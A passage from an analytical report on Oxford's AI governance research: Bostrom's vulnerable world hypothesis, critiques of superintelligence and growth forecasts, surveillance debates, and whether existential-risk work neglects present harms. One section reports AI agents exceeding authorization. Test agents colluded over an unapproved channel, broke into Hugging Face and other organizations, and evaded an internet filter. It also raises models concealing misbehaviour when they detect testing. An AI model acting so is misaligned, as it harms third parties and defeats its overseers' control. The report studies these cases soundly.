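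- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could cause it.

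| Type | Source of the danger | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from a destructive act | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, in some cases with more policing |
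| 0 | A useful technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, though with limited effect |

Milder remedies do little against the first type. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. For example, if there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed for devastation could be anything from 1 to 1,000 with each factor of ten equally likely, cutting the group to 500 helps only when the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. The chance of that is about a tenth, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3 and the full range spans three factors of ten.

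In the surveillance system Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers at monitoring stations respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. That is true only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Based on the population and output figures in the chapter on superintelligence, the total cost is about $1.06 trillion a year, which is 0.8 percent of output with the adjustment and 1.3 percent without it.

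He also argues that waiting for proof could be fatal. Building such a system takes years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so a state might want to build the system early and keep it on standby. But he calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

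Superintelligence has only a small part in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In a note, he classifies the kind of AI race he had modelled with Armstrong and Shulman as a type 2a vulnerability, for which he prescribes global governance. He also warns that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflicts between states worse, so the surveillance system he calls the Panopticon is not his remedy for an AI race. The article doesn't depend on superintelligence, and a reader who considers machine minds impossible still has to answer its argument about engineered diseases. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), who wrote long notes on the hypothesis, called the article important.

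### Doubts that superintelligence is possible

Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher of information at Oxford, rejected the premise in a 2016 essay, *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* He accepted that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but thought them utterly implausible, because nobody knew how to begin building them and people barely understood their own intelligence. In his view, existing software worked well largely because people had adapted the world to suit it.

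Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls the idea an "illusion". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), a notice from Mueller's institute about an earlier version, lists three fallacies he finds in stories of AI doom: that a machine could have a general intelligence like the human kind, that it would have human-like goals, including a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would bring power over the physical world and its institutions.

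Part of this criticism does not apply to the Oxford texts. Bostrom and colleagues define superintelligence by what it can do, and their definition does not require understanding, consciousness or a human kind of mind. The point about survival also has a standard answer. A chess program has no desire to keep its queen, but it defends the piece because losing it makes winning less likely. A system with almost any long task could avoid being switched off for a similar reason. The analogy can't settle whether real systems would do so, because that depends on how engineers train them.

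Floridi's claim that nobody knew how to begin looks much weaker after the past two years' results. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best AI solved about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected and slightly smaller set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. People solve all of them. The best AI scored 0.5 percent in March 2026, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent for September.

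These scores show that one kind of system can do well in fields that once seemed to need separate programs, but not that it exceeds people in nearly every field. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around the model, including features OpenAI designed, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

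Critics still dispute the concept of AGI. After a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived, Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) objected to its *functionalism*, the theory that a mind consists in what a system does. Policymakers do not need to settle this dispute, because a machine that can do a chemist's work may put the chemist out of a job or help a poisoner whether or not it thinks. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes the more practical objection that AGI is too ill-defined to guide research. It cites a poll in which 77 percent of AI experts preferred working on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll predates the results of 2026, and that answer concerns what researchers should do, not what is possible.

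### Doubts about explosive growth

Even if superintelligence is possible, it might arrive slowly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, formerly at the Global Priorities Institute, a neighbour of FHI at Oxford, disputes the idea that an AI able to improve itself would get better at doing so until it far surpassed human intelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that progress can get stuck on its slowest step and runs into physical limits, and that vast increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance.

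Suppose that an AI improves itself by 10 percent in the first round. If every later round also brings a 10 percent gain, its ability after 100 rounds is nearly 14,000 times the original. If each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before, its ability never reaches three times the original, however many rounds follow. The AI keeps improving itself in both cases, so self-improvement alone can't support a forecast of explosive growth.

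Recent measurements offer some support to each side. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. It reports that the figure has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could no longer measure such systems reliably.

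Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and finds a steadier pattern. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. This is close to the trend and fits neither an intelligence explosion nor the slowdown that Thorstad's argument might lead one to expect. However, companies also spent far more on computing in this period, which could hide falling returns.

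Two studies show signs of the bottlenecks he describes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but their software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. However, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

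Slower growth would weaken some of the chapter's aims more than others. The case for rapid decisions and instant global action depends on events moving faster than parliaments can act. But even if the transition took 50 years, the girl in Azerbaijan would still have a claim to a share of the benefits, and digital voters would still be easy to copy.

### Garfinkel's criticism from inside the program

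Ben Garfinkel, who had helped with the manuscript of the vulnerable world article and later led GovAI, raised doubts as an insider. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization in the effective altruism movement, he went through the classic arguments that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction by accident, most of which appeared in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thought these arguments had received far too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers people had committed because of them.

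He objected that they relied on vague concepts such as "general intelligence" and "optimization power", and on toy examples in which a machine given a simple goal pursues it to everyone's ruin. He doubted that a single system would make a sudden, enormous jump in ability. He also questioned the claim that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to learn, since engineers had trained software to recognize faces even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Training might likewise teach a machine what people want.

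Garfinkel's view suggests that a robot's skill and goals would develop together during training, whereas in the classic story the robot first becomes brilliant and then turns out to have a disastrous goal. For example, an early household robot that threw out the cat to keep the floor clean would fail its tests, and the company would correct it long before it became brilliant. The main reply is that a capable robot might behave well in tests because it can tell when it is being tested, in which case the tests would reward concealment.

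Garfinkel still supported the growth of AI safety research and ranked AI among the best subjects for anyone who wanted to improve the long-term future. His criticism removed one argument for the program, the confident story about a single runaway machine, but did not affect Dafoe's other reasons for research, such as the risks of war and concentrated power.

The record since 2020 partly supports him. Epoch's index shows no single jump by one system, and language models have learned a great deal about what people want from ordinary text. But scores on some tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, changed abruptly, and models that know what people want have not always done it.

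### Agents that exceeded their authorization

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

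In another case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's protections against cyberattacks switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, The Next Web reported. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent.

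Mueller's second and third fallacies look less like fallacies after this. The agents did not need human-like desires to do what their operators had not authorized, since an interest in the scoring was enough. They did not need bodies either, because so much of the economy runs on computers that skill with software already brings some power over real institutions. Mueller could fairly answer that people had set the agents to work on hacking and failed to isolate them, and that power over a few badly protected computers is far less than power over the world.

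The incidents also count against the more reassuring half of Garfinkel's argument. Language models can usually explain what "outside your assignment" means, so failure to understand human wishes was probably not the main problem in these cases. However, the companies found these faults during testing and training, as he would have hoped, though after real organizations had been harmed. The events at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, whereas the classic arguments usually describe one machine cleverer than everybody else. The chapter's concern about minds that can be copied in large numbers may fit these events better.

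None of this settles whether superintelligence is near. A program can exceed its instructions without being very intelligent. In 1988 a student's experimental worm spread across the early internet far beyond what he had intended, and nobody took it for a sign of superhuman ability. Hacking also gives quick feedback and has clear measures of success, as mathematics does, so it is one of the first tasks at which AI would be expected to do well. Test scores are similarly limited, because they provide little evidence about work in which success is hard to define or takes years to judge. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that superintelligence is far off. If progress in research, persuasion and management followed progress in mathematics by a year or two, the evidence available in 2026 would look much as it does.

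### Surveillance and concentrated power

Better AI does not answer the political objection and might even strengthen it. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars associated with Copenhagen developed the theory of *securitization*. A leader securitizes an issue when she presents it as a threat to survival and so wins acceptance for measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as detention without trial. In *Existential Security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry apply this kind of analysis to existential risk. They warn that a project to secure humanity as a whole could justify exceptional measures on a global scale and increase the power of those who claim to act for everyone. The article appeared in *Global Policy*, which had also published Bostrom's.

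Other scholars of security disagree about the framing. Nathan Sears had argued in the same journal in 2020 that the survival of humanity deserves its own security framework. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, is more suspicious. The title of his Perry World House essay, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, compares expectations about AGI with religious teaching on the end of the world. He quotes fears about AGI, but also predictions of interstellar travel and wildly abundant energy. His criticism is therefore broader than Hobson and Corry's, since people can justify extraordinary measures by promising paradise as easily as by warning of extinction.

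Bostrom foresaw much of this, writing that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He suggests safeguards, such as a system that works only if several independent bodies give permission. But he says he will discuss the disadvantages very little because they are already well known, so his article only sketches them while covering the advantages in detail. He accepts that, under the hypothesis, the necessary global power could belong to a single dominant state that imposes its will without full legitimacy.

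The objection is strongest when it rests on a point Bostrom accepts, that a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that universal surveillance cuts the chance of devastation from 10 percent to 4 percent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 percent to 10 percent. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should reject surveillance. It might also radicalize some people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual it is meant to control. Different probabilities could justify it, but nobody has good estimates of them.

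Hobson and Corry's argument can show that fear of extinction is politically dangerous, but not that the threat is unreal. If someone found a way to make nuclear bombs from household materials, a government that refused all exceptional measures would have made a terrible mistake. For AI, the measures need not resemble the Panopticon. The most advanced systems need large data centres, and inspecting those would intrude far less on ordinary life than making everyone wear a camera. The chapter by Bostrom and colleagues lists "intensive global surveillance" among the ways to prevent a catastrophe, without distinguishing between these two kinds of monitoring.

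### Policy from uncertain premises

A critic could grant everything so far and still deny that any policy follows. Bostrom and colleagues reason from an assumption whose probability they don't estimate, and they leave concrete proposals to later research. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a sympathetic post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, expresses uncertainty about the paper's "epistemic state", "or even its goal". In 2021, Oxford nevertheless listed the chapter in an impact case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research. The listing shows that the university valued the work, but it isn't evidence that an official had used it. Governments now use the word "superintelligence", but that doesn't make the assumption more certain.

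Other critics look at how assuming that AGI is close affects policy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as central to AI companies' pitch to investors, and critics often complain that such promises draw attention away from present harms. A company's financial interest in a forecast is a good reason to check it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false.

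As with the malicious use report, uncertainty is a poor reason to reject cheap precautions. A measure that costs C and would save B if a danger arose is worth funding when the probability of that danger is greater than C/B. If a research program on how to inspect data centres cost £10 million and would save £100 billion should superintelligence arrive, it would be worth funding at any probability above 0.01 percent, so even Floridi might support it. The objection applies only to policies that are expensive or hard to reverse.

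The value of privacy and the danger of tyranny matter more than price in judging the Panopticon, a system that would watch everyone, but Bostrom leaves both out of his calculation. Losing half of world output for ten years would cost about $400 trillion at the 2017 level, so a system costing about $1 trillion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly risk of such a loss by a quarter of a percentage point. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives officials better reason to fund inspection, testing and research on AI, even if superintelligence never comes. It gives them no comparable reason to build the Panopticon, because AI systems' mathematics scores and break-ins by AI agents are not evidence of how a government would use such a system after the emergency had passed.

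## The charge of neglecting present harms

A reader may accept that superintelligence deserves study and still object that AI systems are hurting people now, and that researchers in Oxford chose to look elsewhere. Critics of work on extreme risks made this objection before Dafoe's program existed and have repeated it since. It combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Neglect.** The Oxford program ignored the harms of AI systems already in use.
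- **Diversion.** Its way of framing the subject drew attention, money and talent away from those harms.
- **Disregard.** It treated the people who suffer them as morally minor.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Astronomers, for example, ignore overcrowded hospitals without taking money from them. A research group could also write often about present harms while newspapers mostly covered its more dramatic warnings.

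### Who made the charge, and against whom

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, complained in the *New York Times* that fears of existential risk were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone 2020) quotes the line. Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a similar complaint in *Nature* that year. Neither article can have been about Dafoe's program, since he came to FHI a year later, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already famous.

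Timnit Gebru, who had spoken at the 2020 NeurIPS workshop that GovAI helped to organize, published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in *Wired* in 2022. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite her for the argument that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall mostly on marginalized communities. They call the result "deferred justice", because it postpones fairness until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

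In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach also argue that long-termism diverts resources from present problems. They criticize MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and a United Nations report, but name no Oxford institute. They point out that money spent preparing for future pandemics can't also treat today's diseases, and add that researchers struggle to get any funding to study how profitable AI applications harm society. They don't doubt the good intentions of philosophers like MacAskill.

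In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines the editorial, placing it among complaints about a debate that had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. The editors were objecting to what politicians and the press discussed, and far more people than a small research group influenced that discussion.

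In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) accuse technology leaders, effective altruists and longtermists of both disregarding present harms and diverting attention from them. They argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that it pushes aside questions about who bears AI's risks and who gets its benefits. They describe Oxford as one of the two places where effective altruism is largely based, and they take their definition of existential risk from Bostrom.

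Bostrom's book also came up in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews with experts about how people talk about AI. One interviewee said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their scenarios easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Most of this criticism concerns a movement, a philosophy or a public debate. It involves Dafoe's program mainly because the program shared ideas and funders with effective altruists. Those ties don't show whether the criticism fits what the program published.

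### Counting the program's publications

GovAI listed its own work every year, so the claim of neglect is fairly easy to check. The count below, made for this report, covers the main research lists in GovAI's reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, which have 38 entries in total. It excludes eight that repeat earlier entries, sometimes under a new title. It also excludes opinion pieces, blog posts, interviews and work that GovAI listed separately.

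The remaining 30 works are sorted by the subject of GovAI's summary. A work is about *present AI* if it concerns systems, companies, policies or research practices that existed at the time, or uses of AI expected within about five years. It is about *future AI* if its argument depends on systems far more capable than those. It is about *both* if it covers both, or if its argument doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

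| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Future AI | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Not about AI | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All works | 10 | 9 | 11 | 30 |

The seven works on present AI are the malicious use report, Ding's two studies of China's AI strategy, and papers on the NeurIPS impact statements, corporate intellectual property, privacy technology and trustworthy AI development. The five on future AI are the research agenda, the chapter on superintelligence, the survey of AI experts, Brundage's paper for the European Parliament, and the Windfall Clause. The six that are not about AI include Bostrom's article on the vulnerable world, which mentions AI only as one danger among several.

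The other twelve are the article on attack and defence, the paper on strategic assets, a syllabus on international security, two publications from one opinion survey, Leung's thesis, Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, and papers on publishing AI research, centralized governance, data efficiency, cooperative AI and antitrust law.

Some works could be classified as about either the present or the future. The NeurIPS rule asked authors to consider the "future societal consequences" of their research, but it was already in force in 2020 and applied to papers people were submitting, so the article about it counts as about the present. The Windfall Clause is harder to classify. Its purpose is to share wealth, which matters to people who care about inequality today, but a company would owe the money only after transformative AI had brought it an extremely large share of the world economy, so the proposal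 counts as about the future.

In 2020 Toby Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* about contact tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone with the coronavirus. The count excludes opinion pieces, and such apps needn't use AI at all. But the count does include a paper on the idea behind the piece, *structured transparency*, which means designing a system so that people can use sensitive data for an approved purpose without also enabling misuse. That paper counts as work on present harms because one of its examples is credit scoring.

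Of the 24 works about AI, 19 deal at least partly with present systems, so the claim of neglect is false as it stands. Reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not change this. Someone could just as easily make the program look preoccupied with the future by citing the 17 works that deal at least partly with future systems.

A narrower version of the claim holds, because GovAI's summaries suggest that none of the 30 works is mainly about discrimination by a system in use. A study of Chinese industrial policy or corporate patents is about AI that exists, but it doesn't help a woman wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. Fairness does appear, alongside safety, security and privacy, in the report on trustworthy development, which OpenAI led.

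The lists also omit some relevant work. Zhang wrote a report for the Brookings Institution on American attitudes to social media algorithms, autonomous weapons and police use of facial recognition. Members of the group joined working groups on fairness and on labour at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits. In 2019 GovAI hosted two DeepMind researchers in Oxford for a talk on fairness in machine learning. But the lists also leave out Dafoe's longtermist forum post and Garfinkel's essay on whether economic history points to a sudden explosion of growth, and they count the chapter on superintelligence under 2018, although it came out in 2020. The zero for future AI in 2020 therefore looks more significant than it is.

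A chart by Prunkl and Whittlestone helps explain why both impressions of the program are partly right. One axis shows how advanced the AI is, and the other shows how far into the future its effects reach. They place the AI Now Institute at current systems and immediate effects, and the Oxford program at long-term effects across the whole range of capabilities. On this view, the program was willing to study today's AI, but mostly for its possible long-term effects on the world. Prunkl worked at FHI, so she knew the program well but was hardly neutral.

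### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why attention to AI safety could either divert attention from AI ethics or add to it. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year on the consequences of AI, 20 about safety and 80 about ethics. If safety stories rise to 50 and the total stays at 100, ethics loses 30 stories. But if alarm about AI makes the editor more interested in the whole subject and the total rises to 150, ethics gains 20. Ethics coverage shrinks only if safety coverage grows by more than the total.

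Häggström cites two early studies from 2023. GPT-4 and two open letters had put existential risk in the headlines that spring. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, which seem to have risen substantially during the rest of the year. But GPT-4 could have increased interest in both subjects, so the rise doesn't show that attention to existential risk helped AI ethics. Friedrich avoided this problem with an experiment, in which people who had first encountered safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

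The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

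Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about it without reducing their worry about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. She was not herself on the existential-risk side of the debate. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but complained that she had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

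The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can be very worried about both kinds of harm, while a foundation that spends more on one has less to spend on the other. They are also limited evidence about the effects of years of press coverage, since participants read only a few headlines.

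*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. An official might worry about biased welfare software and still spend the year preparing a summit on extreme risks because her minister wants one.

Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They want to find arguments that work, so they have no obvious reason to play down a successful one. If so few people join a campaign against extinction, it can't be taking many volunteers from campaigns about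 present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which Prunkl co-wrote, looks at the causal steps in the argument. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from the harm AI is doing. The paper counters that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that worries about extinction may have followed from it. More investment also need not distract anyone from present harms. The paper responds more favourably to the complaint that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

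None of these studies tracks funding, and whether Oxford took money from AI ethics depends on what its funders would otherwise have done. Open Philanthropy openly prioritized risks from advanced AI, so if it had turned Dafoe down, it would probably have funded someone else working on those risks rather than AI ethics. The $250,000 grant that the program shared with Zhang is a more plausible case of competition. GovAI recorded that it came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and AI ethics researchers might well have wanted that money. But the grant was small compared with Open Philanthropy's.

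### Two communities that rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller found about as many papers on AI safety as on AI ethics. If safety researchers were crowding out ethics researchers, they would probably be publishing much more. The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and security, held between 2020 and 2025, and used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 45.9 percent matched only ethics keywords, 44.6 percent matched only safety keywords, and 9.5 percent matched both.

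The two communities were roughly equal in size but mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if authors chose their partners at random. This is the main evidence for what they call a structural divide between the fields.

However, the headline figure of 83.1 percent is a poor guide to the 51 percent of these authors who had a mixed record. The rest had written only on safety (27 percent) or only on ethics (22 percent). The published numbers fit together exactly if the calculation ignores every collaboration with a mixed author. Safety authors kept 73.5 percent of their collaborations within safety, so 26.5 of every 100 were with ethics authors. Ethics authors kept 68.2 percent within ethics, so those 26.5 make up the other 31.8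 percent of their collaborations, and about 57 were internal. In total, about 130 of 157 collaborations were internal, or 83.1 percent.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between safety and ethics depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. Most research networks depend on a few people, and this one does so only slightly more. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics pairs are connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

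Co-authorship is not evidence of who lost money or attention. Two groups may write separately because they compete, dislike each other, or need different skills. Roytburg and Miller also mention an opposing complaint, which they call the "scoping argument". An engineer told that her system should be "just" may not know what to change in the code, and may look for a colleague whose advice is easier to carry out.

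### Present people and future people

The claim of disregard is about moral weight, so evidence from surveys or networks cannot settle it. Suppose a charity can either prevent 100,000 deaths from faulty medical software or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, lowering the extinction risk saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and the charity should fix the software. If a trillion future people count too, it saves over 10 million, about a hundred times as many as fixing the software. Although both calculations give every individual they count the same weight, the people killed by the software count for almost nothing in the second decision.

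Jecker and colleagues object to this result, which they think could justify sacrificing the rights and interests of people alive now. They report that MacAskill accepts that longtermism would move resources away from concerns such as global poverty. Toby Ord defends longtermism by arguing that neglecting the future "privileges a tiny minority of humans" over everyone yet to be born. Jecker and colleagues answer that people who never come to exist are not wronged by it. If they are right, the trillion should not be counted. But that leaves 80,000 against 100,000, and a slightly larger reduction in the risk of extinction would reverse the comparison without counting future people.

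Other critics ask whose suffering people notice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an earlier complaint by one of its authors that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper argues that shifting attention to immediate harms would not be enough, because the usual lists of such harms don't capture what happens in the global South either. One of its examples is Kenya, where organized misinformation was a problem before large language models existed.

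This criticism only partly fits Dafoe's program. The 2018 agenda does not claim that the victims of less extreme harms matter less, and the chapter on superintelligence says everyone should share in AI's benefits. But the agenda discusses people who lose their jobs to machines mainly as a political matter, and they could fairly conclude that Dafoe was not interested in them for their own sake.

The contrast between present and future people has also become less useful. Häggström notes that many forecasts of when AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity have moved from decades away to less than ten years. If these forecasts are right, a catastrophe would kill people alive now, including those AI ethics researchers are trying to protect. He recommends dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", because calling something long-term when it may happen this decade confuses people.

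### Proposals for peace

Researchers tried to reconcile the two sides while the program's output was still small. In 2018 Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk, distinguished "presentists" from "futurists" and called for them to reconcile. A year later Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critics of talk about an AI race, published a short article on bridging the two kinds of concern. They described the communities as "seemingly separate", and Häggström cites them on the continuities between the fields.

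Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble, because they mix up four questions:

- **Capabilities**: does the research concern existing AI or much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts**: does it look at immediate effects or distant ones?
- **Certainty**: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity**: does it cover harms of every size or mainly the largest?

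Policing software can be both a near-term and a long-term concern. It is near-term because the software already exists and its errors are well documented. But if the arrests it leads to feed into the records that train the next version, the injustice could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that researchers who divide the field into near-term and long-term camps will overlook the long-term effects of present AI.

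Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of opponents talking past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important work on superintelligence was and whether anyone could usefully do it yet. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. They praise Dafoe's agenda for being explicit about its focus on extreme risks, but would have liked a fuller explanation of why it has that focus.

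Clearer labels don't settle what people with different priorities could do together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an answer from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon. Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement these agreements made possible.

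Stix and Maas have some historical evidence that experts gain influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and built links to officials and to Soviet colleagues, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. But these are only a handful of cases, and a united group of experts can also be wrong.

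Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for cooperation: military AI, disinformation, how researchers should handle work that others could misuse, and technologies that let authorities steer what people see and think. For example, a civil rights lawyer who wants to prevent wrongful arrests could support the same ban on police use of facial recognition as a longtermist who wants to prevent a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

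Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down suddenly. In this example, if a company produced software that made no mistakes, the lawyer might lose part of her reason for the ban, while the longtermist would be more afraid. They also warn that a quick agreement on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that allies may settle for a phrase like "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything.

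Dafoe replied in the *Handbook* chapter that presenting the approaches as in conflict is "unlikely to be helpful and is often misplaced", and cited Prunkl and Whittlestone in support. He recommended *scalable governance*, meaning work on pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme problems later. He took AI safety research as his model, since it began with thought experiments about superintelligence and increasingly turned to experiments on existing systems.

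Under this proposal, regular audits of hiring software would be a good project, because the auditors could learn methods that they might later use on more dangerous systems. A fund to compensate people wrongly accused of fraud because of a welfare algorithm would be harder to justify, since people would learn little from it about advanced AI, even though the accused need the money. Scalable governance is a good answer to the charge of neglect and may reduce competition for resources. It does less to address disregard, because it still prioritizes present harms by how much work on them would help with later problems.

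*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) has the same difficulty. It argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, and presents this as a way to connect the two fields. The argument gives longtermists who accept it a new reason to care about present harms, but AI ethics researchers didn't need another reason to care about them.

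### How the proposals fared

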